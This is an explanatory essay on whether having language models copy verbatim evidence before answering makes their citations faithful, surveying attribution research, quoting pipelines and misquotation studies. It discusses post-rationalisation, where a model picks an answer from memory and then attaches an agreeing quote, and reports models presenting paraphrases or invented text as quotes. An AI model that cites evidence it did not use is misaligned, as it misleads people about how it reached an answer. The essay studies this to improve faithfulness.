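# Does extracting verbatim evidence before answering make language model reasoning more faithful?

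## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful to the evidence it quotes?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the prompt, the text the model has already written, and the weights it learned in training. Models sometimes write fluent but false statements, so many systems give the model a source text and have it cite the passages that support its answer. In one version, usually called quote-first or extract-then-answer, the model copies out passages word for word before it answers. The hope is that the answer will then be based on the copied words.

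A small invented case shows the parts. Suppose the source is this:

> Workers completed the Eiffel Tower in March 1889. It was the tallest structure in the world for four decades. In 1930 the Chrysler Building in New York took the record.

A user asks which building took the height record from the Eiffel Tower. The model copies the sentence "In 1930 the Chrysler Building in New York took the record" and then answers "the Chrysler Building".

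Almost any current model would name the Chrysler Building without a source, because the fact appears many times in its training data. So that output doesn't show whether the model used the quote to reach its answer, though most people who saw it would assume it did.

Here the user supplied the source. More often, a search step finds it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A search over a document collection picks out passages that match the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in view. The knowledge stored in the model's weights is called parametric memory, and the document collection is called non-parametric memory, which an operator can update by swapping documents. A model using RAG can still draw on its parametric memory. RAG also doesn't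 produce quotes by itself. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that designers have to add a mechanism for pointing back to the documents.

### Four questions about a quote

Somebody who asks whether the Chrysler quote is "good" could mean at least four things.

The first check is whether the quoted words are in the source. They would not be if the model had copied "In 1931 the Chrysler Building". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines exact match as a function that returns 1 when a piece of output occurs word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. A program can compute this once someone has decided whether a changed capital or a lost line break counts as a difference. A quote that passes is a verbatim match.

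A quote supports an answer if its text is enough to establish the claim. The sentence about March 1889 would match the source verbatim but would not support the answer. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, the paper on DeepMind's question-answering system GopherCite, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) told human raters to mark an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them of the whole answer with no extra information. Even the good quote falls slightly short of that standard if it is applied strictly, because a reader who sees only the quote can't tell what "the record" refers to.

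To score thousands of answers, researchers often replace human raters with an entailment model, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. Its only inputs are the source and the claim, so it has no information about the system that wrote the claim.

An answer can be supported by the evidence it quotes and still be false, because a source can be wrong or can mean something other than what it literally says. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, citing a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem behind the Red Bull case. If no web page states that the drink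 does not make wings grow, a system that must quote something has nothing to quote for the true answer, so the requirement to quote makes the false one more likely.

Reading a model's output cannot show whether the quote influenced the answer, because that depends on how the model produced the answer. Earlier research on explaining model decisions met the same difficulty. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the decision. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as the power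 to convince, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful.

### The definition of a faithful citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, carried this idea over to citations. Let D be the set of documents that the search step retrieved, and let s be a statement in the answer that expresses a claim c. A citation that links s to a document d is faithful if three conditions hold:

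- d belongs to D, so the model had the document as context;
- d supports c;
- d causally affected c.

The definition distinguishes the cited statement s from the claim c because models often attach a citation to very few words. In one example, the cited statement is the single word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The definition concerns whole documents, but it also applies to quotes if we tighten the last condition to require that the copied passage itself influenced the answer, rather than some other line of the same document.

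Wallat and colleagues call the support condition "correctness" and note that earlier work often called it "faithfulness". A paper that reports a high faithfulness score may therefore have measured only whether one text supports another.

Their worked example uses the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The search step returns two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a document. This could have happened in three ways.

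If the model took the answer from document 1 and cites document 1, the citation is faithful. But any large model already has this fact in its weights, so it may have recalled "Berlin" and then looked for a passage that agreed, perhaps just by matching the word. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. A model that post-rationalises may cite document 2, which mentions Berlin but does not establish that it is the capital, and any decent support check will catch that. It may also cite document 1, in which case the output is identical to what the faithful process would have produced. An entailment model gives the two outputs the same score because it receives the same two texts both times.

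So the definition needs a test that goes beyond the output. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that any faithful citation should meet. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach its answer another way, such as from other evidence or memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same unless the answer changes too. Their experiment tests the second condition.

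Suppose an editor changes document 1 so that it names Bonn, and the model still writes "Berlin". The model may never have used document 1. Or it may have used the document before the edit, and taken another route, relying on memory, only once the document contradicted it.

Deleting the document instead of editing it raises a related problem. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, distinguish whether the text of a passage contributes to a response from whether the knowledge in it does. The two are equivalent when the passage is the only source of the fact. When the fact is also in the model's weights, removing the passage may change nothing, so a low influence score could mean that the passage was irrelevant or that it was relevant but redundant. "Causally affected" is therefore easier to interpret for a fact found only in the minutes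 of last week's meeting than for the capital of Germany, which is also in the weights.

That is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend this for a more general reason. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and every method would fail a yes-or-no standard.

### Evidence that backs a claim and evidence that produced it

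Worledge and colleagues supply the vocabulary for the underlying distinction. Corroborative attribution finds sources that back a claim, by exact match, by valid paraphrase or by entailment. Contributive attribution finds sources that led the model to produce it. In their paper the contributive kind covers training data only, and the comparison is with a model trained without the source in question. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, moved the idea to passages in the prompt, where the comparison is far cheaper because nobody has to retrain anything. One deletes the passage and recomputes how probable the original answer is:

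contribution of a passage = log P(answer | question, all passages) − log P(answer | question, all passages except that one)

A large positive value means that the answer becomes much less likely without the passage.

Corroborative and contributive evidence can each occur without the other. In post-rationalisation, a source supports the statement but did not lead the model to produce it. The reverse happens if the model misreads the Eiffel Tower text and writes that the tower came down in 1930. A corroborative search would find no support for that statement in the source, but a contributive search would return the sentence the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a case of this type to argue that contributive attribution is useful in its own right, because it shows whoever is correcting the error where it began.

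Worledge and colleagues also observe that corroboration doesn't depend on which model wrote the output. If a different model had written "Berlin", document 1 would support it just as well. So even an accurate measure of corroboration cannot show that the model got its answer from the source. A faithful citation in Wallat and colleagues' sense must be both corroborative and contributive.

Whether citations should meet that standard is less obvious. *Citation Failure* (2025) treats their goal as corroborative, which means showing that a passage supports the statement, and treats contributive attribution, or identifying the passage that produced the statement, as a related but separate task. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, hold that a citation implies both support and contribution. Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify what the reader wants the citation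 for.

Some readers use the quote to check the answer. If the words are in the source, the source is reliable and the words establish the claim, then the claim stands, even if the model settled on it first and found the quote afterwards. People often have good reason to reach an answer first and check it afterwards, as when a doctor remembers a dose and then looks it up. Quotes suit these readers well, and Menick and colleagues chose them over links to whole pages because a specific passage is quicker to appraise.

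Abbas and colleagues take a stricter view, that a passage agreeing with a claim does not help confirm it if the model did not derive the claim from that passage. This seems too strong when the reader opens the passage and reads it. It fits better when the reader only sees that a citation exists, because a model that searches for agreement will often find some. But even a reader who checks the quote can be misled, because a search for agreement can pass over a correction two paragraphs later, and someone who reads only the quote will miss it too.

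A post-rationalised quote is false information for anyone who uses it to learn how the model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Wallat and colleagues want a guarantee that the model used the document it cites, because people can judge an answer by the credibility of its source only if the answer really came from that source.

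The difference also shows up when sources change. A hospital might run a RAG system over its dosing guideline and then revise the guideline. If the system based its earlier answers on the guideline, its new answers should follow the revision. If it answered from memory and attached a quote that agreed, its answers may not change, and nobody could have foreseen this from the earlier output.

### Why the order of quote and answer matters

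Many systems work in the opposite order to the Eiffel Tower example. In a cite-after system the model writes a claim and then attaches a quote or citation to it. GopherCite is one of these: its output format puts the claim first, then the document title, then the quote. Menick and colleagues write the probability of the whole output as a product:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

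The quote does not appear in the factor for the answer. When the model writes the answer, the quote does not yet exist, so the copied text cannot have influenced it. The passage that the quote comes from still can, because the documents are in the prompt throughout. A cite-after citation is therefore faithful when the model points back to a passage that it did draw on, and the procedure does little to ensure that it will. Menick and colleagues are open about this: they rewarded agreement between answer and evidence, and made no attempt to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the answer. (In a longer answer the line blurs a bit. A quote attached to the first sentence is already on the page when the model writes the second.)

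A quote-first system reverses the product:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(quote | question, documents) × P(answer | quote, question, documents)

Probability theory permits both factorisations for any pair of texts, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which text influenced the other. The causal difference comes from the order in which the model writes them. When the quote comes first, the copied words are part of the model's input as it writes the answer, so each answer token can depend on them. The quote can then act as a mediator, an intermediate text through which the source affects the answer. This is a reason to expect the quote to influence the answer more than it does in cite-after.

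Quoting before answering gives us reason to expect that the quote influences the answer, but does not guarantee it. The full documents are still in the prompt, so the model can answer from them directly, or from parametric memory, without using the quote. Memory can also affect which quote the model chooses. If its weights already favour "Chrysler Building", it may copy the sentence about the Chrysler Building for that reason, which makes the quote a post-rationalisation even though it comes before the answer.

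Schreieder and colleagues sort systems by whether retrieval comes before, during or after the writing of the answer, with a separate class for systems where the user supplies the evidence. The order of searching is separate from the order of quoting, because a system that retrieves first can still cite last. Wallat and colleagues describe a design that does this, in which the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations, and a second, independent search then looks for support. They call its citations unfaithful "by design", along with those of systems that answer with no documents at all and search afterwards. For the design that reads first, this is best taken as a judgment of the procedure, because the second search might by luck return the passage that shaped the answer, and that citation would meet all three of their conditions. When the model itself cites the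 retrieved documents as part of its answer, they say only that the result may be faithful.

An evidence bottleneck closes one of the open routes by giving the answering step the extracted quotes but not the rest of the source. The last factor becomes P(answer | quote, question), so the source can affect the answer only through the quotes, although the step that picked them may already have determined the answer. The model can also still answer from memory, unless the source contains information that training could not have supplied, as the minutes from last week do.

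## How do systems quote evidence before they answer?

The simplest quote-first system is a single prompt that holds the source, the question and an instruction to quote before answering. As before, the answer can depend on the quotes and on the rest of the source:

P(quotes | question, source) × P(answer | quotes, question, source)

In *Reduce hallucinations*, a page of its documentation, Anthropic advises users of its Claude models to have the model extract word-for-word quotes from documents of more than 20,000 tokens before it starts the task. In the page's example, a review of a privacy policy, Claude first copies out the passages most relevant to European and Californian privacy law, or writes that it found none. It then analyses them, referring to each quote by number, and is instructed to base the analysis only on the quotes.

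The model can ignore that last instruction, because the whole policy is still in the prompt and nothing stops it from using a clause it didn't copy. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says only that quoting first helps Claude focus on the relevant content and ignore the rest. Its example is a physician's assistant that quotes from a patient's records and appointment history, then lists information that would help with the diagnosis. The advice goes back at least to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023), a case study of two ways to improve recall over long documents, one of which was extracting quotes.

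OpenAI's advice is looser and makes verbatim quotation optional. For inputs above roughly 10,000 tokens, OpenAI (2025) suggested that the model first write a short internal outline of the relevant sections, then tie the claims in its answer to named sections. Where the answer depends on a date or a threshold, the model should "quote or paraphrase" it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models, has no advice to quote first. That omission is weak evidence that quoting has stopped helping, since the guide mostly covers writing style, coding and finishing long tasks.

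Newer models also complicate the order of events. Many of them write out reasoning before the visible reply. According to Anthropic, this thinking is always on in several current Claude models, and at high effort Claude Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply. A prompt that asks for quotes at the top of the reply then produces something like this:

P(reasoning | question, source) × P(quotes | reasoning, question, source) × P(answer | quotes, reasoning, question, source)

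If the model settles on "the Chrysler Building" while reasoning and then looks for a sentence to copy, the reply is laid out as a quote-first answer even though the model chose the answer before the quote, as in cite-after. The model might equally have collected its quotes while reasoning, and the visible reply would be the same.

### Splitting the job into two calls

A designer can also call the model twice, once for the quotes and once for the answer. If the second call includes the source again, the answer depends on this:

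P(answer | checked quotes, question, source)

The answer can still draw on any part of the source, but the model has to process the source twice. Between the two calls, a program can check each quote and discard the bad ones. The second call doesn't include reasoning from the first unless the designer passes it on.

With an evidence bottleneck, the second call leaves the source out:

P(answer | checked quotes, question)

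The answering step cannot recover a sentence that the first call missed, so a poor extraction does more damage here. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), on question answering for research, includes two extraction prompts. In the first, the model must return a list of spans for each document, most relevant first, or an empty list if nothing is relevant. It must copy complete sentences or paragraphs and keep the original wording, capitals and punctuation. In the second, the model must return the whole passage that a researcher would highlight, including any sentences that introduce the topic or interpret the result.

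This would fix the Eiffel Tower quote, which left "the record" unexplained. If the model also copies the sentence before it, about the tallest structure in the world, the evidence passed to the answering step will show which record the Chrysler Building took.

The idea is older than these prompts. Menick and colleagues describe WebGPT, a 2021 system built on GPT-3, as searching repeatedly, collecting short snippets, and passing them on for question answering. GopherCite instead received thousands of tokens of uncurated text.

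### Attribute First, then Generate

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate pipeline for writing long answers and summarizing several documents. It gives each output sentence its own set of source spans. The researchers tried it by prompting Gemini Pro, a 2023 Google model, and by fine-tuning PRIMERA, a much smaller model with 447 million parameters.

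When given a question, the model first copies the spans that answer it, about 100 words in all and never more than 200. In one worked example from the prompts, the question is what colour the carpet was at the Oscars and why it wasn't red. The copied spans include "reimagine the carpet color", "The celebrated carpet at the Oscars" and "will be a 'champagne' color this year", plus one about the move from daytime arrivals to the evening. A program then searches the documents for each span by string matching and discards any it cannot find, including misquotes of the right passage.

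In the second step, the model plans its text. The program puts markers around the remaining spans, numbers them, and cuts each document off after its last marked span. The model then groups the numbers into clusters, one for each sentence it will write, and lists the clusters in the order the sentences will appear. The four carpet spans form one cluster.

In the third step the model writes one sentence per call. It receives the next cluster and the sentences so far, and has to cover all the marked spans and nothing else. Slobodkin and colleagues write this as

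P(next sentence | earlier sentences, next cluster)

and the cluster then serves as the sentence's citation, with no further search. For the carpet, the example sentence reports that the red carpet became champagne to suit the change from day to evening.

But the formula leaves something out. In the prompted version, the spans sit inside their documents, with the unmarked text still around them. So the probability is really closer to this:

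P(next sentence | earlier sentences, next cluster, question, surrounding documents)

The carpet sentence shows the difference. None of its four spans contains the word "red", which appears in the question and in an unmarked part of one document. The extra word is harmless here. In the experiments, human raters found 109 sentences that their spans did not fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the span or the one next to it. One summary named Obama where the span had only "the president", though a model could also fill in that name from memory. Slobodkin and colleagues infer from the pattern that the writing step, which still has access to the source, adds details from the text around the spans.

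Besides the quoted evidence, each new sentence can draw on the answer's earlier sentences, which are included for readability. When the researchers removed them and compared 113 sentences, about 30% had been more cohesive with the earlier text included. Without it, an answer about the Ohio River gave the river's length twice.

A shorter variant merges planning and writing into one call, in which the model assigns spans to each sentence, drafts the sentences, and then polishes the text. The citations come from the plan. Human raters compared this variant with a cite-after baseline called ALCE, in which the same Gemini model writes each sentence and then adds the numbers of whole documents in brackets.

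| | Answers: ALCE | Answers: Attribute First | Summaries: ALCE | Summaries: Attribute First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported, human raters | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Sentences supported, entailment model | 49.8% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 72.8% |
| Sentences with no citation | 26.9% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Cited text per sentence, in tokens | 2,153 | 48 | 844 | 75 |
| Seconds for a person to check a text | 59 | 35 | 47 | 22 |

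Quoting evidence first most clearly helps the person checking the output. Citations were about 45 times shorter for answers and 11 times shorter for summaries, and checking time fell by 41% and 53%, respectively. Raters found the quote-first answers about as fluent as the baseline's but slightly less helpful (4.5 versus 4.7 out of 5).

Support rose for answers and fell for summaries. The drop for summaries is partly due to the difference in citation length. A citation to a whole article covers nearly anything the model took from it, while a 75-token citation doesn't fully support a statement if one detail came from the next line. Slobodkin and colleagues point out that a reader can always open the full document when the spans fall short, though this takes back some of the time that short citations save.

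I would not lean on the entailment model's figure of 49.8% for ALCE's answers.

The human raters, who read the same kind of citations, put support at 87.6%, probably because the entailment model performs poorly on 2,000 tokens of cited text. But the human figures are also uncertain, since raters agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.37 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) and the test sets held only 45 questions and 65 sets of articles. The seven-point lead is therefore suggestive at most.

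The pipeline is also slower. Selecting and writing took about 50 seconds per summary, compared with 9 for ALCE, and about 10 seconds per answer, compared with 7.

### Forcing the quote to match

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing a bad quote, whereas string matching catches one after it is written. Before each token, a language model gives every possible next token a score. Software can set the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which reduces their probability to zero and redistributes it among the permitted tokens. For example, if the model is quoting the Eiffel Tower text and has just written a capitalized "In", it cannot produce "In 1931" because the only continuation in the source is "1930".

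For their fine-tuned models, Slobodkin and colleagues used a version of this that forbids any n-gram (a run of n tokens) that does not occur in the source. A larger n makes the rule stricter. If n were 2, and each word were one token, the model could still write "Workers completed the Chrysler Building in March 1889", because every pair of neighbouring words in that false sentence occurs in the Eiffel Tower text. If n were 3, the rule would block the sentence at "completed the Chrysler". To guarantee that quotes longer than n tokens are verbatim, the software has to track its position in the source.

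A quoted span can match the source exactly and still be a poor citation. The fine-tuned variant that selected and grouped its spans in one step scored 48.9% for support on summaries. Extending each span to its full sentence raised the score to 83.9%. Some of that rise may come from the entailment model handling whole sentences better than fragments, but the fragments also often contained too little information. The fine-tuned models had to produce at least five spans for every answer and thirty for every summary, regardless of how much relevant text the documents contained.

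GopherCite, a cite-after system from 2022, used constrained decoding. Once the model opens a quotation in its special output syntax, the software permits only exact text from the document the model has named. Without this constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after a brief round of fine-tuning. Menick and colleagues list advantages of putting the claim before the quote, including being able to compute the probability of an answer without considering the evidence and to have the model find evidence for a claim that someone else supplies.

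The quotes in GopherCite still affect which response the user sees. The system generates many candidate responses, each based on a single search result, and shows the user the one that scores highest on a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Within each candidate, the quote comes too late to shape the claim, but a candidate with a weak quote is likely to lose to one with a better quote. Raters judged the chosen responses both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest scores, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

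### Pointing to a line instead of copying it

Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature in which the model cannot miscopy a quote because software does the copying. The software first splits the source into sentences. The model then outputs a compact reference to a location, and the software looks up the words and inserts them. For example, if the source is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the reply states that the grass is green, the citation gives characters 0 to 20 of the document and includes the text of the first sentence. The model uses no output tokens for the quoted words.

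The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that these pointers are valid, meaning that the cited location exists, but the sentence there may not support the claim. It also reports that in Anthropic's evaluations, the feature cited the most relevant passages significantly more often than prompting alone. The feature attaches citations to claims within the reply, so it isn't a quote-first system.

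Developers who build their own pointers have to choose what unit of text each one refers to. OpenAI compares whole documents, blocks such as a paragraph, and ranges of lines. Line ranges are the most exact, but the company warns that models find them harder, and it recommends blocks for most systems. Its template tells the model to place the citation after the sentence it supports, so this is also a cite-after method, and never to invent an identifier or a line range. A program can reject an identifier that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that the model wrote line 43 instead of line 34. In one respect this is worse than a copying error, because a slightly misquoted sentence is still recognisable, while a slightly wrong line number produces an exact quotation of the wrong text.

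Pointers can work in a quote-first system as well, but they change what the mediator contains. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a task in which the model must give both an answer and the numbers of the lines that support it. In its example, line 1,284 of a long text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. A model that writes "1,284" before it answers has put a number in front of the answer, where a copied quote would have put the words. To use the evidence, it has to go back to the line in the source. A designer can avoid this by having software look the lines up between two calls:

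P(line numbers | question, source) × P(answer | text of those lines, question)

This is an evidence bottleneck with no copying errors. In the brandade case, though, line 1,284 doesn't show that the dish contains fish, so the answering step would still have to combine the quote with parametric memory to answer correctly.

### Citing during writing or afterwards

Most head-to-head comparisons of timing leave quote-first out. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared models that produce text and citations in one pass with models that attach citations to a finished draft. In the basic one-pass prompt, the citation follows each sentence:

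P(sentence | earlier text, question, source) × P(citation | sentence, earlier text, question, source)

The post-hoc method waits for the whole answer:

P(answer | question, source) × P(citations | whole answer, source)

(In some of their set-ups, the model writes the draft without the source.) Both are cite-after methods, but they differ in how much the model has written by the time it cites.

Nearly all the tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The fairest comparison gave both methods the same kind of search step. In that comparison, post-hoc citation had higher coverage, the share of reference citations that appear in the response, on all four datasets. One-pass citation had higher correctness, which combines the precision and recall of the citations, on three. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, one-pass citation scored 77% for correctness and 70% for coverage, against 67% and 75%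 for post-hoc. Adding the search step often mattered more than the timing of citation. On FEVER, it raised one-pass correctness from 27% to 77%.

Human raters found every claim backed by its cited source in 78% of post-hoc responses and 69% of the others. They also found citations that were fabricated or came from outside the collection in 37% of post-hoc responses and 41% of the others. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes work based on such results, but those averages mix methods that differ in much more than when they add citations. Some of the automatic scores are also hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same way, yet one method on FEVER has 88% recall and 27% coverage. On the ALCE questions, post-hoc citation scored 88% for correctness without search and 34% with it, the opposite of the paper's general finding.

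*Attribute First, then Generate* includes a closer test of quote-first against cite-after in an appendix. Slobodkin and colleagues had Gemini write answers and summaries without citations, then searched the same documents for support. The method turned each sentence into queries, found matching four-sentence passages, and compared what the passages and the sentence implied. An entailment model classified 50.2% of sentences in answers and 67.8% in summaries as supported by these passages. The quote-first variant in the table above reached 89.3% and 72.8%, and its citations were about a third as long for answers and half as long for summaries.

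The cite-after method was at a disadvantage, however, because it kept passages that contradicted a sentence as well as passages that supported it, so some of its citations were bound to fail a support check. The quote-first scores would also have been just as high if Gemini had first chosen an answer and then picked spans to fit it.

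## How often are quotes wrong, or too thin to support the answer?

Any published rate of misquotation depends on how far a quote may differ from its source before it counts as wrong. A strict matching rule rejects a quote with a straight apostrophe where the source has a curly one. Looser rules allow such differences but also miss some real errors.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinical question answering, accepts a quote if it matches the source in any of three ways. An exact match has the same characters as the source. A normalised match has the same characters after a program converts both texts to lower case, standardises quotation marks and dashes, collapses repeated spaces, and removes bullets and reference markers. An elided match contains an ellipsis, and the fragments around it appear in the source in the same order. The program ignores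 fragments shorter than ten characters if at least two longer ones remain.

Here are the verdicts on six possible quotes from the Eiffel Tower passage:

| Quote | Verdict |
|---|---|
| In 1930 the Chrysler Building in New York took the record | Exact match |
| in 1930 the chrysler building in New York took the record | Normalised match |
| In 1930 the Chrysler Building … took the record | Elided match |
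| In 1931 the Chrysler Building in New York took the record | No match |
| In 1931 … the Chrysler Building … took the record | Elided match |
| Workers completed … the Chrysler Building | Elided match |

The last two quotes shouldn't pass. The program skips "In 1931" because it is only seven characters long, so it misses the wrong year. The final quote joins the start and end of the passage into a statement the source doesn't make. These loopholes hardly affect the study, because elided matches made up at most 2.1% of quotes for thirteen of its fourteen models. They would matter more for models that often shorten their quotes, as some do.

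### Misquotation in six models

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) measured misquotation on 67 questions adapted from a working veterinary service. Six models each received up to ten research articles per question and wrote answers averaging about 31 excerpts each. The procedure was cite-after, and each excerpt came with its line numbers in the source.

A program searched for each excerpt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the ones the program couldn't find. The last three columns below come from subtracting the study's cumulative percentages.

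| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Exact or elided, anywhere in the source | Formatting differs | Paraphrase | Fabricated, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 94.9% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 88.6% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 87.8% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 93.6% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
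| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 55.5% | 6.6% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

The matching rule changes the models' ranking as well as their rates. GPT-5.4 ranks fourth under the exact rule but second when quotes shortened with ellipses count as matches, because it shortens its quotes so often. Five of the six models have fabrication rates below 2%, and many of their quotes that the exact rule rejects are shortened or differ only in formatting. For the sixth, Mistral Small 4, almost a quarter of excerpts are paraphrases presented as quotes, and about one in seven contains invented text.

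Differences of a point or less in this table don't mean much. Gemini's sorting agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 test cases, and it sorted its own excerpts as well as other models'. Claude Opus 4.6 also scores a point lower when the search of the whole source allows ellipses (88.6%) than when it doesn't (89.6%), which can't happen if allowing ellipses only relaxes the matching rule.

Accurately copied excerpts did not always support the answers. Veterinary professionals and students checked 4,986 small claims taken from these answers and judged almost half unsupported by their excerpts. They were told to pass a claim if they could reasonably infer it from the excerpt, which is a fairly lenient standard. Mistral Small 4 wrote only a sixth of the answers, so its misquotations can't explain most of the unsupported claims.

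An unsupported drug dose is more dangerous than an unsupported sample size, so VetScore weights each claim by the harm it could do if it were wrong. A model first splits the answer into claims, then rates the harm potential *h* of each from 1 to 5 and decides whether the excerpts support it (*v* = 1) or not (*v* = 0). The score is

1 − Σ h^2.426 (1 − v) / Σ h^2.426

where the sums run over all the claims. Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that, if all five levels of harm were equally common, claims at level 5 would carry half the weight. Suppose an answer gives a dose of methotrexate (level 5) and the number of dogs in a trial (level 2), and the excerpt supports only the number of dogs. Half the claims have support, but the score is 0.10. If the excerpt supported only the dose, it would be 0.90.

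### From a verbatim quote to full support

The clinical study separates bad copying from thin evidence more clearly. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. All fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with each claim written out in full and followed by a marker containing a short verbatim quote, so this study also uses cite-after.

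A program removed the markers from the answers, and DeepSeek-v4-flash picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim. The researchers then checked whether each claim had a citation, whether at least one of its quotes passed a matching rule, and how much of the claim the quotes supported. DeepSeek-v4-flash also judged the support, from only the question, the claim and the quotes.

These are the results for seven of the models, as shares of all the claims each one made:

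| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
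| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

The two small models at the bottom lose many of their claims early. Only 45% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes were exact. Another 24% matched after normalisation, and almost all the rest failed. GPT-4.1-mini copied about as badly, but it also tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer, where the study credited them only to the last claim. When the researchers let a citation cover the five claims before it, the model's coverage rose from 50% to 86%, so those citations weren't missing, though a reader might find their placement inconvenient.

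Every quote Claude Opus 5 produced passed a matching rule, and 99.5% matched exactly. But the quotes fully supported only 244 (38%) of the 645 claims that had a verbatim quote. They partially supported 399 and did not support the other 2. In one answer, the model advised telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

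Most claims that fell short added details like this one. For Claude Opus 5, 347 of the 401 did. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the quote, as when "should" becomes "must". A few claims widened the group of patients or turned an association into a cause.

Claude Opus 5 fully supported about 38% of its quoted claims, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4. Part of this gap is due to Claude Opus 5 writing longer sentences, which contain more details to support. But even among claims of under 25 words, Claude Opus 5 fully supported 59% and GPT-5.4 81%. If Claude Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of short and long claims but kept its own success rate at each length, its overall rate among quoted claims would have risen only to about 45%.

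Claude Opus 5's problem was more likely which words it quoted than how many. It copied roughly 1.2 characters of evidence per character of claim, about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Gemini's rate of full support was twice as high.

#### Better quotes were often available

Zhang and colleagues next checked whether the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had read. For partly supported claims with an added detail, DeepSeek-v4-flash searched those sections for a passage stating the missing part, and a program confirmed that the passage was verbatim. It found one for 316 of 345 such claims by Claude Opus 5. Counting claims with such a passage as supported would raise Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to 92.7%.

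Those higher figures are probably slightly too high, because the program checked that each new passage was in the source, but no separate judge checked that it supplied the missing support. Still, they suggest that most of the added details were in the guidelines but the models had not quoted them. They do not show whether the models took the details from the guidelines or from memory.

The problem was partly caused by the prompt's request for a "SHORT" passage. Replacing this with a request for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" raised full support among quoted claims by 11.3 points on average and made quotes about 27% longer. As a share of all claims, full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, but by only about one point for Gemini 3.6 Flash. It fell for GPT-4.1-mini because the model attached fewer citations and copied them less accurately.

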